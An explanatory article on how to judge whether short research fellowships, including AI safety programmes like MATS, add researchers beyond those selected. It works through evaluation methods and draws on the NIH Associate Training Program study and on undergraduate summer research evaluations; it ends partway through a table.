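# Do short research fellowships produce lasting researchers? The evidence, and what it means for AI safety

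## Why a high success rate does not show that a programme works

A short research fellowship is a fixed-length programme, lasting from a few weeks to about three years, in which a newcomer does research under an experienced mentor. Government institutes, universities and charities run them in many fields, usually hoping that some participants will make a career of research. Organisers tend to judge these programmes by counting the alumni who stay in the field. MATS, an AI safety fellowship whose initial programme lasts 12 weeks, states in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. A funder would also want to know how many of them do so because of MATS, which nobody can work out from that figure alone.

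AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, partly by making them do what people intend. Some of this harm comes from misuse, such as cyberattacks, and some from malfunction; the Australian government's summary page *International AI safety report 2026* lists both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out research that might help, from assessing the risks of AI systems to developing trustworthy, secure and reliable ones.

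The usual training for a researcher is a PhD, and *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that it is still the better preparation for people who want to lead AI safety research. But a PhD takes years, and many people in the field think they have only a few years before AI systems become far more powerful. A PhD student also needs several years of a supervisor's time, while a fellow needs a few months of a mentor's, and MATS Research concluded from 23 interviews in late 2025 that organisations lack senior researchers who can mentor newcomers. Weronika Żurek, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, gives an expected total of 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing such fellowships in 2026, and puts the acceptance rate of many of them below 3%. With selection that severe, many alumni would do well even if the fellowship taught them nothing.

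### What the programme added

Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people, and 80 of them are still doing research three years later. Its persistence, the share of participants still doing research at a stated time after the programme, is 80% at three years. Now suppose that 65 of the same 100 people would have been doing research at that point without the fellowship. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without the programme, which here is 15 more people in research, or 15 percentage points.

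The cost per researcher rises more than fivefold if we count only the researchers whom the programme added. If each place costs $40,000, the cohort costs $4 million. That is $50,000 for each of the 80 researchers, or about $267,000 for each of the 15 whom the programme added. The higher figure may still be a good price.

Nobody can observe the 65, the number of fellows who would have stayed anyway. If the true figure were 75, the programme would have added 5 researchers at $800,000 each. If it were 50, the programme would have added 30 at about $133,000 each. The success rate is 80% whichever figure is right. Suppose another fellowship chose 100 people who were unlikely to stay, and 40 of them did. If 10 would have stayed anyway, that fellowship would also have added 30 researchers, with a success rate of 40%.

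Organisers sometimes compare their alumni with graduates in general, which feels like a fairer test. Suppose 20 in every 100 ordinary graduates of the same subjects are in research after three years. The fellows are 60 percentage points ahead, and the gap splits into two parts:

80 − 20 = (80 − 65) + (65 − 20) = 15 + 45

The 15 is the counterfactual effect. The 45 is the selection effect, the part of participants' success that comes from whom the programme admitted rather than what it did for them. Selection usually makes a programme look more effective than it is, but it can do the opposite. A programme that deliberately admits people with poor prospects may help them a lot even if they do no better than the average graduate.

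The effect also depends on when fellows are counted. Suppose 10 of the 65 would have needed two extra years to enter research without the fellowship, and 80 fellows are in research at both one year and three. The effect is 25 people after one year (80 against 55) and 15 after three. A fellowship that mostly helps people enter research sooner will have a large effect early and a smaller one later, and the early effect may reasonably matter if a field needs researchers soon.

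Laura Thomas-Walters points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that an alumnus who gets a job adds to the field only if the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. If 10 of the 15 extra researchers took posts that equally able people would have filled, the field gained 5. Even careful follow-up of participants cannot show who else the employers would have hired, so somebody has to ask the employers.

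### How evaluators estimate the missing number

In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay treats retention after one, two or three years as fairly straightforward to measure. He calls the counterfactual question, what fellows would have done without the fellowship, the "Golden Egg". No one can observe the same person both with and without a fellowship, so evaluators either ask participants to guess what they would have done or use other people as a comparison group.

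Some stand-ins are much better than others, and evaluators have graded the methods. The What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth's *Guide to scoring evidence using the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale* (2016) scores them from 1 to 5. The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), which reviews education research for the US Department of Education, decides whether a study meets its standards and, if so, whether it does so with or without reservations. The two agree on most of the order that follows, from weakest to strongest. Each grade is the highest that a study of that type can earn, so a badly run study of a stronger type can be worth less than a careful one of a weaker type.

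**Alumni surveys** can overstate a programme's success rate if people who stayed in research are more likely to reply. If 48 of the 80 researchers in the invented cohort answer a survey, and only 4 of the 20 people who left research do, 92% of respondents will be researchers, compared with 80% of the cohort. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns of this bias in MATS's own 2025 survey, which was opt-in and leaned heavily towards engaged and successful alumni.

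Many surveys also ask alumni whether they would have had the same career without the programme. The What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth gives this method no score, because the counterfactual is purely the respondent's opinion. In *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) compared participants' judgements of three American employment programmes with the effects measured in randomised trials. They found essentially no relationship in two of the programmes and a modest one in the third, perhaps because its survey worded the question differently. Their earlier paper, *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, found that participants in one of these programmes gave it more credit when they had received more services, had ended up doing well, or had improved since they started, which suggests that they used these as a guide to its effect. Fellows may be better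 judges than job seekers, but they too have seen only one of the two outcomes they are comparing.

**Matched comparisons.** The evaluator finds non-participants who resemble the participants on recorded traits such as grades, or gives more weight to those who do. A common technique is to estimate each person's probability of taking part (the propensity score) from these traits, then compare people with similar scores. The choice of traits matters a great deal. *Broadening participation*, a study of training programmes for American undergraduates, matched students on 11 traits, including grades, major subject and the intention to become a research scientist. Including intention is valuable because grades alone could pair a determined future scientist with an equally clever student who wanted to be a lawyer.

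Matching can mislead when fellows and non-fellows differ in ways the evaluator did not record. A selection committee may have chosen between two people with identical grades because of something in their references or interviews that also later kept the chosen person in research. Matching can also fail when a programme admits nearly everyone of a certain type, which leaves nobody similar to compare them with. On its own, matching scores at most 2 out of 5.

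**Institutions before and after they join a scheme** Sometimes a funder pays whole universities to run a programme, and they join in different years or not at all. Suppose the share of graduates entering research rises from 12% to 18% at universities that join, and from 9% to 13% at similar ones that do not. The estimated effect is the 6-point gain minus the 4-point gain, or 2 percentage points. The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups, so this method can score 3.

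This comparison assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. That assumption fails if a university joins because it is already building up its laboratories, or if it hires a new dean in the same year. The effect may also be too small to detect in a university's average. If only one student in 20 takes part, a 20-point effect on participants changes the average by one point.

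**Near-miss applicants** applied and came close to admission but did not take part. They wanted the same thing as the fellows, and the committee rated them nearly as highly. In the strict version of this comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, a fixed cut-off score decides who is admitted, and the evaluator looks for a jump in later outcomes at the cut-off. Both evaluation bodies rank this design above the before-and-after method. It can score 4 on the Maryland scale and meet the Clearinghouse's standards without reservations.

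A comparison earns that grade only if the organisers applied the cut-off, nobody adjusted scores to move applicants across it, and nothing else changes at the same point. Fellowship admissions often don't meet these conditions. Mentors choose the people they like, or a committee overrules the scores, and the comparison is then closer to a matched one. Rejection can also have its own effect, by discouraging people or leading them to join a rival programme. And the result applies to applicants near the cut-off, so it is weak evidence about the best few fellows, who may account for much of a programme's value.

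The other difficulty is that cohorts are small. Thomas-Walters recommends the near-miss method for AI safety, where programmes already score applicants and reject most of them, but she expects most cohorts to be too small to analyse alone and would pool several programmes. A rough calculation supports her expectation. If a study compared 30 fellows with 30 near-misses, and the true success rates were 80% and 65%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 percentage points either way. A typical result would therefore be compatible with anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 37. The study would need roughly 140 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect, and more in the strict version of the method, which relies mainly on people close to the cut-off.

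In a **randomised trial**, chance decides who is offered a place, usually through a lottery among applicants whom the organisers consider good enough. Any initial differences between those who are offered a place and those who are not are therefore due to chance, including differences in traits that nobody recorded. This is the only design that can score 5.

Trials still go wrong, most often in the follow-up. People who lost the lottery have little reason to answer emails three years later. Suppose every fellow replies, and 80% are in research. In a comparison group of 100, all 65 who are in research reply, but only 15 of the 35 who left do. The survey then finds 65 out of 80, or 81%, in research, which hides the fellowship's true effect of 15 points. People may also decline the place they won, and evaluators should still count them in their assigned group, because dropping them reintroduces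 selection bias. If four in five accept, and the offer raises persistence by 12 points, the effect on those who took part is 12 divided by 0.8, or 15 points, provided that the offer had no effect on those who declined. Losers of the lottery may also join a similar fellowship elsewhere. The trial then compares the fellowship with its rivals, which may be more useful to a funder.

### Odds ratios

Many studies of research training report odds ratios because logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. In the invented cohort, the odds of being in research are 80/20, or 4, with the programme and 65/35, or about 1.86, without it, so the odds ratio is about 2.15. Fellows are about 1.23 times as likely to be in research with the programme as without it (80/65), so reading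 the odds ratio as "2.15 times as likely" overstates the difference.

| In research with the programme | In research without it | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio of probabilities | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 15 | 1.23 | 2.15 |
| 40% | 20% | 20 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 4% | 2% | 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 |

Odds ratios and risk ratios are nearly equal when an outcome is rare, but they diverge as it becomes more common. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, say that an odds ratio can safely be read as a risk ratio only when the outcome occurs in less than about 10% of people. The share of people who stay in research is often far above that. They also describe a newspaper report that Black patients and women with chest pain were 40% less likely than white patients or men to be referred for a heart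 test. The journalist had misread an odds ratio of 0.6 as a risk ratio, and these patients were actually 7% less likely to be referred.

A reader who knows the rate in the comparison group, *p*, can convert an odds ratio (OR) back into a ratio of probabilities:

ratio of probabilities = OR / (1 − *p* + *p* × OR)

With an odds ratio of 2.15 and *p* of 0.65, this gives 1.23 again. The conversion is only approximate when the study adjusted its odds ratio for other traits. Without *p*, an odds ratio shows the direction of an effect but not how many people it affected.

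### Entering research, staying in it, and doing it well

"Success" covers at least three outcomes, and a programme can affect one without the others. Two of them are entering research, for example by starting a doctorate or a research job, and staying in it. Measured persistence depends on the date chosen and on what counts as research. A count of everyone who "works in AI safety" may include policy staff and event organisers. Thomas-Walters suggests measuring full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, which an evaluator can mostly check from public profiles without a survey. The persistence rate also depends on the denominator. If 90 of 100 fellows enter research and 80 remain, the rate is 80% of fellows but 89% of entrants.

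Doing good work is the hardest of the three to measure. Evaluators usually fall back on papers and citations, which take years to accumulate and depend partly on the mentor, whose name may be on the fellow's first paper. Looking only at those who stayed can also mislead. Suppose the 65 people who would have been researchers anyway write 4 papers each, and the 15 whom the programme added write 2 each. The programme raises the total from 260 papers to 290, but the average per researcher falls from 4 to about 3.6, as if the fellowship had made people worse. Dividing by all 100 people admitted, and counting those who left as having written no papers, gives 2.9 papers each with the programme and 2.6 without it.

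## Young doctors at the National Institutes of Health, 1965 to 1975

The Associate Training Program brought young physicians to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency in Bethesda, Maryland, to do research for two or three years. It began in 1953 with about 15 physicians and had 229 at its peak in 1973. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019, revised 2021) studied 3,075 men who reached the program's interview stage between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended. It followed their careers to 2017, when the youngest man was 65, so it covers who entered research, who was still in it decades later, and how much each man published.

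Associates usually arrived after an internship and a first year of residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. Each worked under an NIH investigator. Research associates spent most of their time in the laboratory, while clinical associates divided theirs between the laboratory and patients in NIH's research hospital. Staff associates also learned to administer research. NIH ran basic science courses after hours. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen, an investigator there in the early years, thought it important that associates work on problems they chose themselves and not only on their supervisors' projects.

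### How the draft changed who applied

Under a 1950 law known as the Doctor Draft, the US government could call up physicians as a separate group. After the government tightened the exemptions in 1967, it drafted about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year. NIH associates became officers of the US Public Health Service, and their time there counted as military service. More than 4,000 new doctors met their service obligation at NIH between 1953 and 1973, according to *Drafting Doctors*, a history from the American Association of Immunologists.

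A research post therefore appealed to many people who had no plans to become researchers. In 1963 about 21% of eligible male graduates applied, and NIH selected 53 of 1,464 applicants. By 1971 the share may have been close to 80%, although Azoulay and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for that year. Anthony Fauci, who later directed NIH's infectious disease institute, recalled: "I came down to the NIH because I didn't have any choice." In the year after the 1973 peace accords, which effectively ended the draft, NIH could not fill its places.

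This programme is unusually informative because the military draft led many doctors to interview at NIH who would otherwise probably have gone into ordinary medical practice. They were still stronger candidates than the average graduate, averaging 0.9 publications before applying, compared with 0.3 in a small sample of other male graduates. But about 60% of them had published nothing. Admission was not random, because NIH still chose whom to take.

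### The lost index cards

Most of the application files no longer exist, but the index cards of successful applicants survived. Khot and colleagues used them in 2011 to compare attendees with a random sample of medical school faculty. Attendees were twice as likely to have become department chairs and three times as likely to have become deans. But everyone in the comparison group already had an academic post, so the study could not show whether the programme had turned anyone into a researcher.

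In 2015 the NIH archivist Barbara Harkins found boxes of cards at the National Archives for applicants whom NIH had interviewed and rejected. Historians had assumed these cards were lost. Azoulay and colleagues then traced the applicants' careers through medical licences, CVs, obituaries and staff directories, and lost track of only 13. They left out 33 women and 22 graduates of foreign medical schools, whose reasons for applying may have had little to do with the draft.

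The rejected interviewees are near-miss applicants in a loose sense, since they had passed the same first screen as the attendees. No scores or rankings survive, so Azoulay and colleagues had to adjust for recorded traits, which makes the study closer to a matched comparison than to a true near-miss comparison.

Only one of the 1,146 non-attendees seems to have served in the Vietnam theatre. Many non-attendees received research training at university hospitals, and attendees spent only about six months longer in training overall. The study therefore estimates the effect of training at NIH compared with training elsewhere. A comparison with doctors who had no research training might have shown a larger effect.

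### Weighting by the chance of admission

The attendees had stronger credentials than the non-attendees. 38% of them belonged to a national honour society for medical students, compared with 26% of the non-attendees, and they were nearly twice as likely to have gone to Harvard. This selection must explain some of their later success. Azoulay and colleagues tried to correct for it by weighting each man according to his estimated chance of admission.

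They began by estimating the probability that a man with a given record would attend. Their statistical model started with about 370 possible predictors and kept about 150 of them. These included publications, a PhD, the medical school, the hospital where the man planned to train, and the number of NIH institutes to which he had applied. If *e* is the estimated probability, the weights are:

attendee's weight = 1 / *e*

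non-attendee's weight = 1 / (1 − *e*)

A man with a strong record who did not get in receives a large weight because he represents the many similar men who did. Suppose, for example, that NIH interviews 100 men with strong records and admits 80, and interviews 100 with weak records and admits 40.

| | Attended | In research later | Did not attend | In research later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong record | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
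| Weak record | 40 | 22 (55%) | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| All | 120 | 82 (68%) | 80 | 36 (45%) |

The programme adds 15 percentage points in each row, but the raw gap is 23 points because most of the attendees had strong records. With the weights applied, each strong attendee counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each weak attendee 1/0.4 = 2.5 times. Each strong non-attendee counts 5 times and each weak one about 1.67 times. Both groups then count as 100 strong and 100 weak men. After weighting, 65% of attendees and 50% of non-attendees are in research, so the gap is 15 points, which is the true effect.

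That calculation gives the average effect across all interviewees. The effect on attendees alone can be estimated by counting each attendee once and each non-attendee *e* / (1 − *e*) times, which gives the comparison group the same mix of records as the attendees.

Weighting made attendees and non-attendees similar on the traits that Azoulay and colleagues had recorded. For example, attendees had published an average of 1.0 papers and non-attendees 0.6 before weighting, but both averages were about 0.8 afterwards. As with matching, the groups may still differ on unrecorded traits. There were also few comparable non-attendees for the men whose predicted probability of attending was close to 1.

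For publications and other later-career outcomes, the 2021 revision multiplies this weight by a second one, based on each man's chance of leaving research as soon as he finished training. This is meant to compare what the two groups would have produced if everyone had stayed in research. The adjustment is debatable, since getting people into research jobs was much of the programme's purpose, but it makes only a modest difference. The estimated gain in publications is 64% with the second weight and 69% without it.

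### Jobs and publications

The table gives the main results from the 2021 revision. The "basic adjustment" column adjusts only for the year of graduation and whether the man already had a PhD.

| Outcome | Non-attendees | Attendees | Difference, basic adjustment | Difference, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job in research | 46% | 69% | 21 points | 17 points |
| Last job in research | 30% | 52% | 22 points | 19 points |
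| First job in academia | 57% | 76% | 16 points | 11 points |
| Publications after training | 37 | 78 | +92% | +64% |
| Citations | 1,988 | 5,131 | +132% | +78% |
| NIH grants, in 2015 dollars | $4.5 million | $12.4 million | +156% | +85% |

The 17-point effect has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The estimate for the men who attended is slightly lower, at 15 points. If that is right, about 54 of every 69 attendees who started out in research would have done so without the programme.

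Attendees were about 1.4 times as likely as non-attendees to start in research, based on an odds ratio of 2.17 and the 46% of non-attendees who did so. The abstract of the revised paper uses the odds ratio to describe attendees as "twice as likely" to choose a research-focused job.

The effect was still there in the men's last jobs, meaning the ones they held in 2017 or just before they retired or died, usually more than 30 years after training. By then the share of attendees in research had fallen from 69% to 52%, and the share of non-attendees from 46% to 30%, so the gap between them barely changed. If NIH had only helped men into research a few years sooner, the non-attendees should have caught up.

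In 2019, Azoulay and colleagues had estimated the gain in publications at 68% after weighting and 93% before, so the revision changed little. After weighting, attendees published nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1% as non-attendees did, so the extra papers were not mainly minor ones. Attendees also trained about 62% more people who went on to win one of NIH's main grants for independent researchers.

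Seven attendees won Nobel Prizes and no non-attendee did, but we can learn little about the programme's effect from counts this small. Azoulay and colleagues combined the Nobel with three other honours, including election to the National Academy of Sciences, and found that 7.7% of attendees had received at least one, against 2.2% of non-attendees. The weighted effect is 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from almost zero to about 5.

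Among the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing before they applied, attendees from the ten most common medical schools went on to publish 170% more than non-attendees from those schools. Among applicants from other schools, the difference was 68%. The programme's apparent benefit was therefore at least as large for men who had not yet published. That counts against the idea that NIH merely selected people who were already becoming scientists, although an interviewer could have seen promise in someone with no papers.

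The programme's cost is uncertain because NIH does not disclose enough of its internal budget. Azoulay and colleagues assume about $100,000 per associate per year in 2019 dollars, or $200,000 for a two-year place. If 15 of every 100 attendees began research careers because of the programme, each extra researcher would have cost about $1.3 million. This probably overstates the extra cost, since clinical associates also treated patients and the men would have needed some other training anyway. Azoulay and colleagues argue that one discovery could repay the programme's cost many times over. Two alumni, Joseph Goldstein and Michael Brown, found the cause of an inherited form of high cholesterol, and their work led to statins. The study cannot establish whether someone else would soon have made the same discovery.

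### A lasting change in the kind of research

NIH had deliberately put wards next to laboratories on each floor of its research hospital. The leadership wanted physicians to take questions from the bedside to the laboratory and bring the answers back, an approach now called translational research. Goldstein and Brown's work, for example, began with patients they had seen at NIH.

To find out whether alumni kept this style, Azoulay and colleagues sorted the alumni's papers by their subject terms, which are assigned by indexers at the National Library of Medicine, not by authors. Papers with laboratory terms but no disease terms counted as basic science, and papers with both counted as translational. The other two groups were clinical trials and other clinical work.

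Among the 2,584 men who published at least once after training, attendees produced 120% more basic science papers than non-attendees after weighting, 54% more translational papers and 54% more clinical trials. For other clinical papers the difference was 12%, which could easily be chance. The difference in basic science had already appeared during training.

Azoulay and colleagues call this imprinting, meaning that people who enter a new environment at an impressionable stage take on its habits and keep them after they leave. They also use it to argue against selection as the explanation. They reason that an interviewer might spot a good researcher but could hardly have picked out an aptitude for translational research in particular. But the largest difference was in basic science, which weakens this argument. A young doctor who preferred laboratory work to patients could have said so at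 his interview, and he would probably have gone on to do laboratory work wherever he trained.

### The third year

About 1,300 associates stayed for exactly two years, which was enough to meet their military obligation, and 596 stayed for three or more. Compared with non-attendees, and after weighting, the two groups differed a good deal:

| Difference from non-attendees | Two years | Three years or more |
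|---|---|---|
| Publications | +49% | +106% |
| Citations | +42% | +153% |
| More likely to start in a research job | 17% | 26% |
| More likely to end in a research job | 24% | 24% |

By the end of the second year, the mentors knew each man's work well and could encourage the best researchers to stay. The men who most enjoyed research also had the most reason to ask to stay. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the result needs "a great deal of caution" for this reason, and it does not establish that fellowships should last three years. The last row adds to the doubt, since the men who stayed longer published far more but were no more likely to finish their careers in research.

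The paper takes the difference between two-year and three-year associates as a sign that associates were learning skills. If NIH's prestige had produced the whole effect, two years should have been nearly as good as three, because an employer would see the same name on the CV. However, the same pattern would appear without any extra learning if the best men stayed longer.

Twelve men left within a year, and their later careers resembled those of men who did not attend, but twelve is too small a sample to show whether a one-year programme would have worked.

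### What the interviewers may have seen

The war also produced what looked like a natural experiment, in which chance sorts people into groups somewhat as a randomised trial would. In 1969, 1970 and 1971 the government held lotteries that gave each young man a draft number based on his birthday. If a low number had pushed some doctors towards NIH, perhaps because they prepared their applications more carefully, evaluators could have compared the careers of men with low and high numbers, since only chance would have separated the two groups.

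Azoulay and colleagues tried to use the draft lotteries to estimate the effect of NIH training among the 1,898 applicants whose birth years the lotteries covered. The government had called the numbers of 978 of them, but these men were no more likely than the others to attend NIH. Medical students had already postponed their service to study, and as doctors they were liable for service whatever their number. Since the lotteries did not change who received the training, the researchers could not use them to estimate its effect.

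The remaining assumption is that, among men with the same recorded traits, admission was as good as random. Azoulay and colleagues concede that this looks untenable at first sight. The selectors had received transcripts and references, and they met the applicants in person. The researchers had no references or interview notes, only the index cards and whatever they could look up later. NIH documents list research interest and ability among the grounds for the final choice. Even after the first screen, men with two or more publications were 20% more likely to get in than men with none. Interviewers presumably also favoured signs of promise that are missing from the data.

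Azoulay and colleagues argue that nobody could judge these applicants well, and they cite research suggesting that unstructured interviews add little to a CV. Donald Fredrickson, who served on the selection committee and later ran NIH, recalled that the choice was extremely difficult because few applicants had done any research. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, was interviewed by a man whose wife, a poet, complained that his colleagues seldom talked about books. Varmus thought his literature degree had helped him more than his interest in hormones.

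These recollections come from people who made the selections or were selected, and they show only that selection was noisy. A noisy process can still favour better candidates on average. *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes the final decisions more to the unpredictability of interviews than to signs of aptitude missing from the data. That claim goes too far, because nobody has the records to check it.

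Azoulay and colleagues calculated how strong the hidden selection would have to be to explain away their results. The unrecorded traits would need to matter about 1.7 times as much as the recorded ones for publications, and about 1.5 times as much for NIH grants. The usual benchmark for a robust result is 1. This is somewhat reassuring, but the recorded traits were fairly crude, and the selectors might well have learned more from a professor's frank reference than from all of them.

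Other checks raised or lowered the estimate for publications. Comparing men who had graduated from the same school in the same year with similar publication records raised it from 64% to 92%. Removing the tenth of applicants with the most extreme weights lowered it to 52%, and removing a fifth lowered it to 46%. Excluding the non-attendees who were least likely to have had research training lowered it to 48%. These effects are all large, and only a lot of hidden selection could reduce them to nothing, but much less could halve them. The programme therefore probably did create researchers, though perhaps fewer than the weighted figures imply.

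### Whether it would work elsewhere

Azoulay and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to other programmes. The draft sent an unusually large share of the country's best young doctors to one campus, where investigators had plenty of money and little teaching to do. An ordinary fellowship can't reproduce those conditions. The applicants were also nearly all white men, and the sample included only two African-American physicians.

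Conditions after the programme were just as unusual. The number of faculty at American medical schools more than doubled between 1975 and 2005, so alumni were looking for research posts in a growing field. Many joined the same expanding departments. According to the paper, this may have helped preserve what they had learned at NIH, because people keep early habits more easily among colleagues who share them.

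Results from the programme's later years partly support this caution. Among men who applied between 1970 and 1972, when most of the rejections occurred, attendance raised publications by 77% and the chance of a first job in research by 17 percentage points. For applicants from 1973 to 1975, the effect on first jobs was 13.5 points, but publications rose by only 15%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain may have shrunk because applicants were weaker once the draft was ending. According to the paper, it is more likely that good research training had become easier to find outside NIH, so rejected applicants lost less. If so, the effect of a fellowship depends partly on what training its applicants could get elsewhere.

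For people designing programmes now, the study highlights three features: attendees arrived early, often before doing any serious research; the cohorts were large; and the training encouraged independence. The evidence for each is thin. A large cohort might have helped by giving attendees future collaborators, but they wrote 12% of their papers with people they had met in training, compared with 13% for non-attendees. The evidence on independence is slightly better. When they led their own research, attendees published about 29% more papers that outranked the best work of their training years, though this result was on the edge of statistical significance.

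The study can't separate the effects of these features from one another or from the effect of NIH's prestige. Azoulay and colleagues therefore recommend that programmes with more applicants than places plan their evaluation before they admit anyone. They find it odd that biomedical researchers rely on randomised trials to test treatments but rarely use them to test their own training.

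## Summer research for undergraduates

Unlike the NIH associates, who were qualified doctors and spent two or three years in research, many undergraduates try research for a single summer. The best-known American scheme is the National Science Foundation's Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REU), which pays universities to host groups of students, many of them from other colleges. It began in 1986, and the first sites were in place by 1987 (National Research Council, *Assessing the Value of Research in the Chemical Sciences*, 1998). Projects usually last ten weeks. Students receive a stipend and often free room and board (Campus Technology, *Undergrads Who Do Hands-on Research More Likely to Pursue STEM Doctoral Degrees*, 2018), which matters to anyone who would otherwise need a summer job.

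*Bruins-in-Genomics* (Coller, Beggs and colleagues, 2022) describes a fairly typical eight-to-ten-week programme in computational biology at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Students spend the first two weeks in workshops, learning to program and to analyse genetic sequencing data. They then join a laboratory, in pairs where possible. A professor oversees each project, and a "daily mentor", such as a graduate student, works with the students on it. The students also attend laboratory meetings, discuss published papers in a weekly journal club, and present a poster at the end. Many programmes also help students apply to graduate school, according to *Ten simple rules for students navigating summer research experiences for undergraduates*.

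Applicants tend to be good students who are well into their degrees. At UCLA their grades averaged 3.6 out of 4, and 77 of the 95 participants whom Coller and colleagues could trace were about to start their third or fourth year. Many are also already inclined towards research. According to *A comparison of applicant and accepted student characteristics to research training programs*, third- and fourth-year students who applied to three such programmes at one university tended to have some research experience and a solid interest in graduate school.

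### What participants reported

Early evaluators mostly asked participants how the experience had affected them, and got encouraging answers. In a national survey of students in research programmes, carried out in 2003 and 2005, 68% said that they had become more interested in a scientific career, and 29% had a new ambition to earn a PhD, meaning that before college they had not expected to earn one. They could therefore have changed their minds well before the programme began. Eagan, Hurtado and colleagues (2013), in *Making a Difference in Science Education*, object that the survey had no comparison group, which matters because students' plans change a good deal during college anyway.

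The organisers of the UCLA programme wrote to 187 alumni, but only 70 answered the survey. Of those, 46 said the programme had inspired them to go to graduate school. Students may also exaggerate when they fill in rating scales. The National Academies' *Undergraduate Research Experiences for STEM Students* (2017), a review of the research on these programmes, describes a check on one such questionnaire, which found that the ratings overstated the increase in students' likelihood of going to graduate school, compared with what they wrote in their own words.

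Other evaluators compared alumni with and without research experience. At one university, 80% of those with it had gone to graduate school, compared with 59% of those without. At the University of Michigan the figures were about 82% and 65%, but 82% of alumni who had done research outside the university's programme had also gone. Eagan and colleagues argue that such comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit, because programmes often set a minimum grade and rely on professors to pick out promising students.

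The National Academies treat the Michigan result as evidence from a randomised trial. But Eagan and colleagues describe it as a comparison of three groups of alumni, one of which had found research by another route and so can't have been randomly assigned. An earlier Michigan study did choose participants at random from among applicants. Those participants were less likely to drop out, most clearly among Black students, but that is a different outcome from going on to research.

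### Similar students across the country

Eagan and colleagues tried to do better with a national sample of 4,152 students at 219 colleges who had entered in 2004 intending to study science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They surveyed the students again in 2008 and weighted them by their estimated chance of joining a research programme, as Azoulay and colleagues did with the doctors. The estimates used traits recorded before or at the start of college, such as test scores, family income and whether the student hoped to earn a PhD.

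Participants were 14 to 17 percentage points more likely to plan graduate or professional study in a scientific field. The gap fell to 9 points when Eagan and colleagues also adjusted for students' experiences during college, including their grades, support from faculty and time spent with graduate students. It is hard to say which estimate is closer to the truth. Keen students seek out professors, so failing to adjust for faculty support would exaggerate the programme's effect. But the programme also introduces students to professors, so adjusting for that support may remove part of the effect.

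The study measured students' intentions rather than their later careers. It counted the health professions as scientific fields, so a student who planned to become a doctor could count as a success. Students reported their plans and their research experience in the same survey, and some may have joined a programme because they had already decided on graduate school. The survey also does not distinguish summer programmes from longer ones.

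Many students who plan on graduate study don't enrol. Eagan and colleagues cite a study of people who finished college in 1993, in which roughly half of those who planned graduate study had enrolled ten years later, compared with 17% of those who did not. If the students whose plans changed enrolled at these same rates, a 14.5-point rise in intentions would raise enrolment by only about 5 points (14.5 × 0.33).

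*Reversing Underrepresentation*, a later study by Hurtado, Eagan and other members of the same team, suggests that this is too low. It followed 7,331 science graduates to 2011, seven years after they entered college. After weighting, those who had been in a structured research programme were about 9 percentage points more likely to have enrolled in a scientific graduate or professional programme. The difference was 14 points for those who had done research with a professor, whether or not in a programme. Before weighting, the gaps were 6 to 8 points larger. But fewer than a quarter of the people contacted answered the 2011 survey, and the weights relied heavily on what students said at 18. A student who became interested in research in the second year, and applied to a programme for that reason, would look the same in the data as one who never became interested.

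### Applicants who did not get in

Comparing participants with other applicants partly addresses this problem, because both groups wanted to do research that summer. Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Science Training Programs*, compared 88 participants from five REU sites with 88 demographically similar applicants whom the sites had not selected. According to Campus Technology, the participants were 48% more likely to pursue a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They also produced more presentations and publications.

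The 48% is a relative difference, so its importance depends on how many of the unselected applicants went on to a doctorate. If 10% of them did, the participants' rate would be about 15%, a gain of 5 percentage points. If 30% did, it would be about 44%, a gain of 14 points.

Matching on demographic background does not control for how the sites chose participants, since they may have picked keener applicants or those with better references. The extra presentations are also weak evidence of a lasting effect, since many summer programmes end with a presentation.

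*Undergraduate Summer Research Programs and Graduate School Outcomes* (2015), a study of psychology graduates, most of them Black, found a different result. It combined lists of summer programme participants and other alumni with national records of completed degrees, then compared accepted applicants, rejected applicants and graduates who had never applied. Applicants completed advanced degrees at a higher rate than non-applicants, but accepted and rejected applicants completed them at similar rates. In a smaller group who answered a survey, those who had done summer research were not significantly more likely to start or finish a master's degree, after adjusting for grades.

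The programmes would have appeared to work if the study had compared participants only with people who never applied. The similar rates are even more discouraging if the selectors favoured stronger applicants, because the accepted group should then have done somewhat better even without any help from the summer. But some rejected applicants may have found research elsewhere, and the study could have missed a modest difference. A master's degree in psychology is also a poor measure of a research career, because many people take one to practise.

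### Students who turned down a place

Coller and colleagues compared only people who had been offered a place, so the selectors' judgement did not determine who was in which group. Between 2016 and 2018, 111 students attended the UCLA programme and 72 declined. The two groups had similar grades (averaging 3.6 for participants and 3.7 for decliners) and similar proportions of women and of ethnic minorities underrepresented in science. The researchers used web searches and alumni surveys to find out what the students did next. The paper appeared in 2022, so the follow-up was at most about six years, and shorter for many students.

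| Outcome, among graduates with follow-up data | Attended | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Any graduate school | 69 of 92 (75%) | 34 of 58 (59%) |
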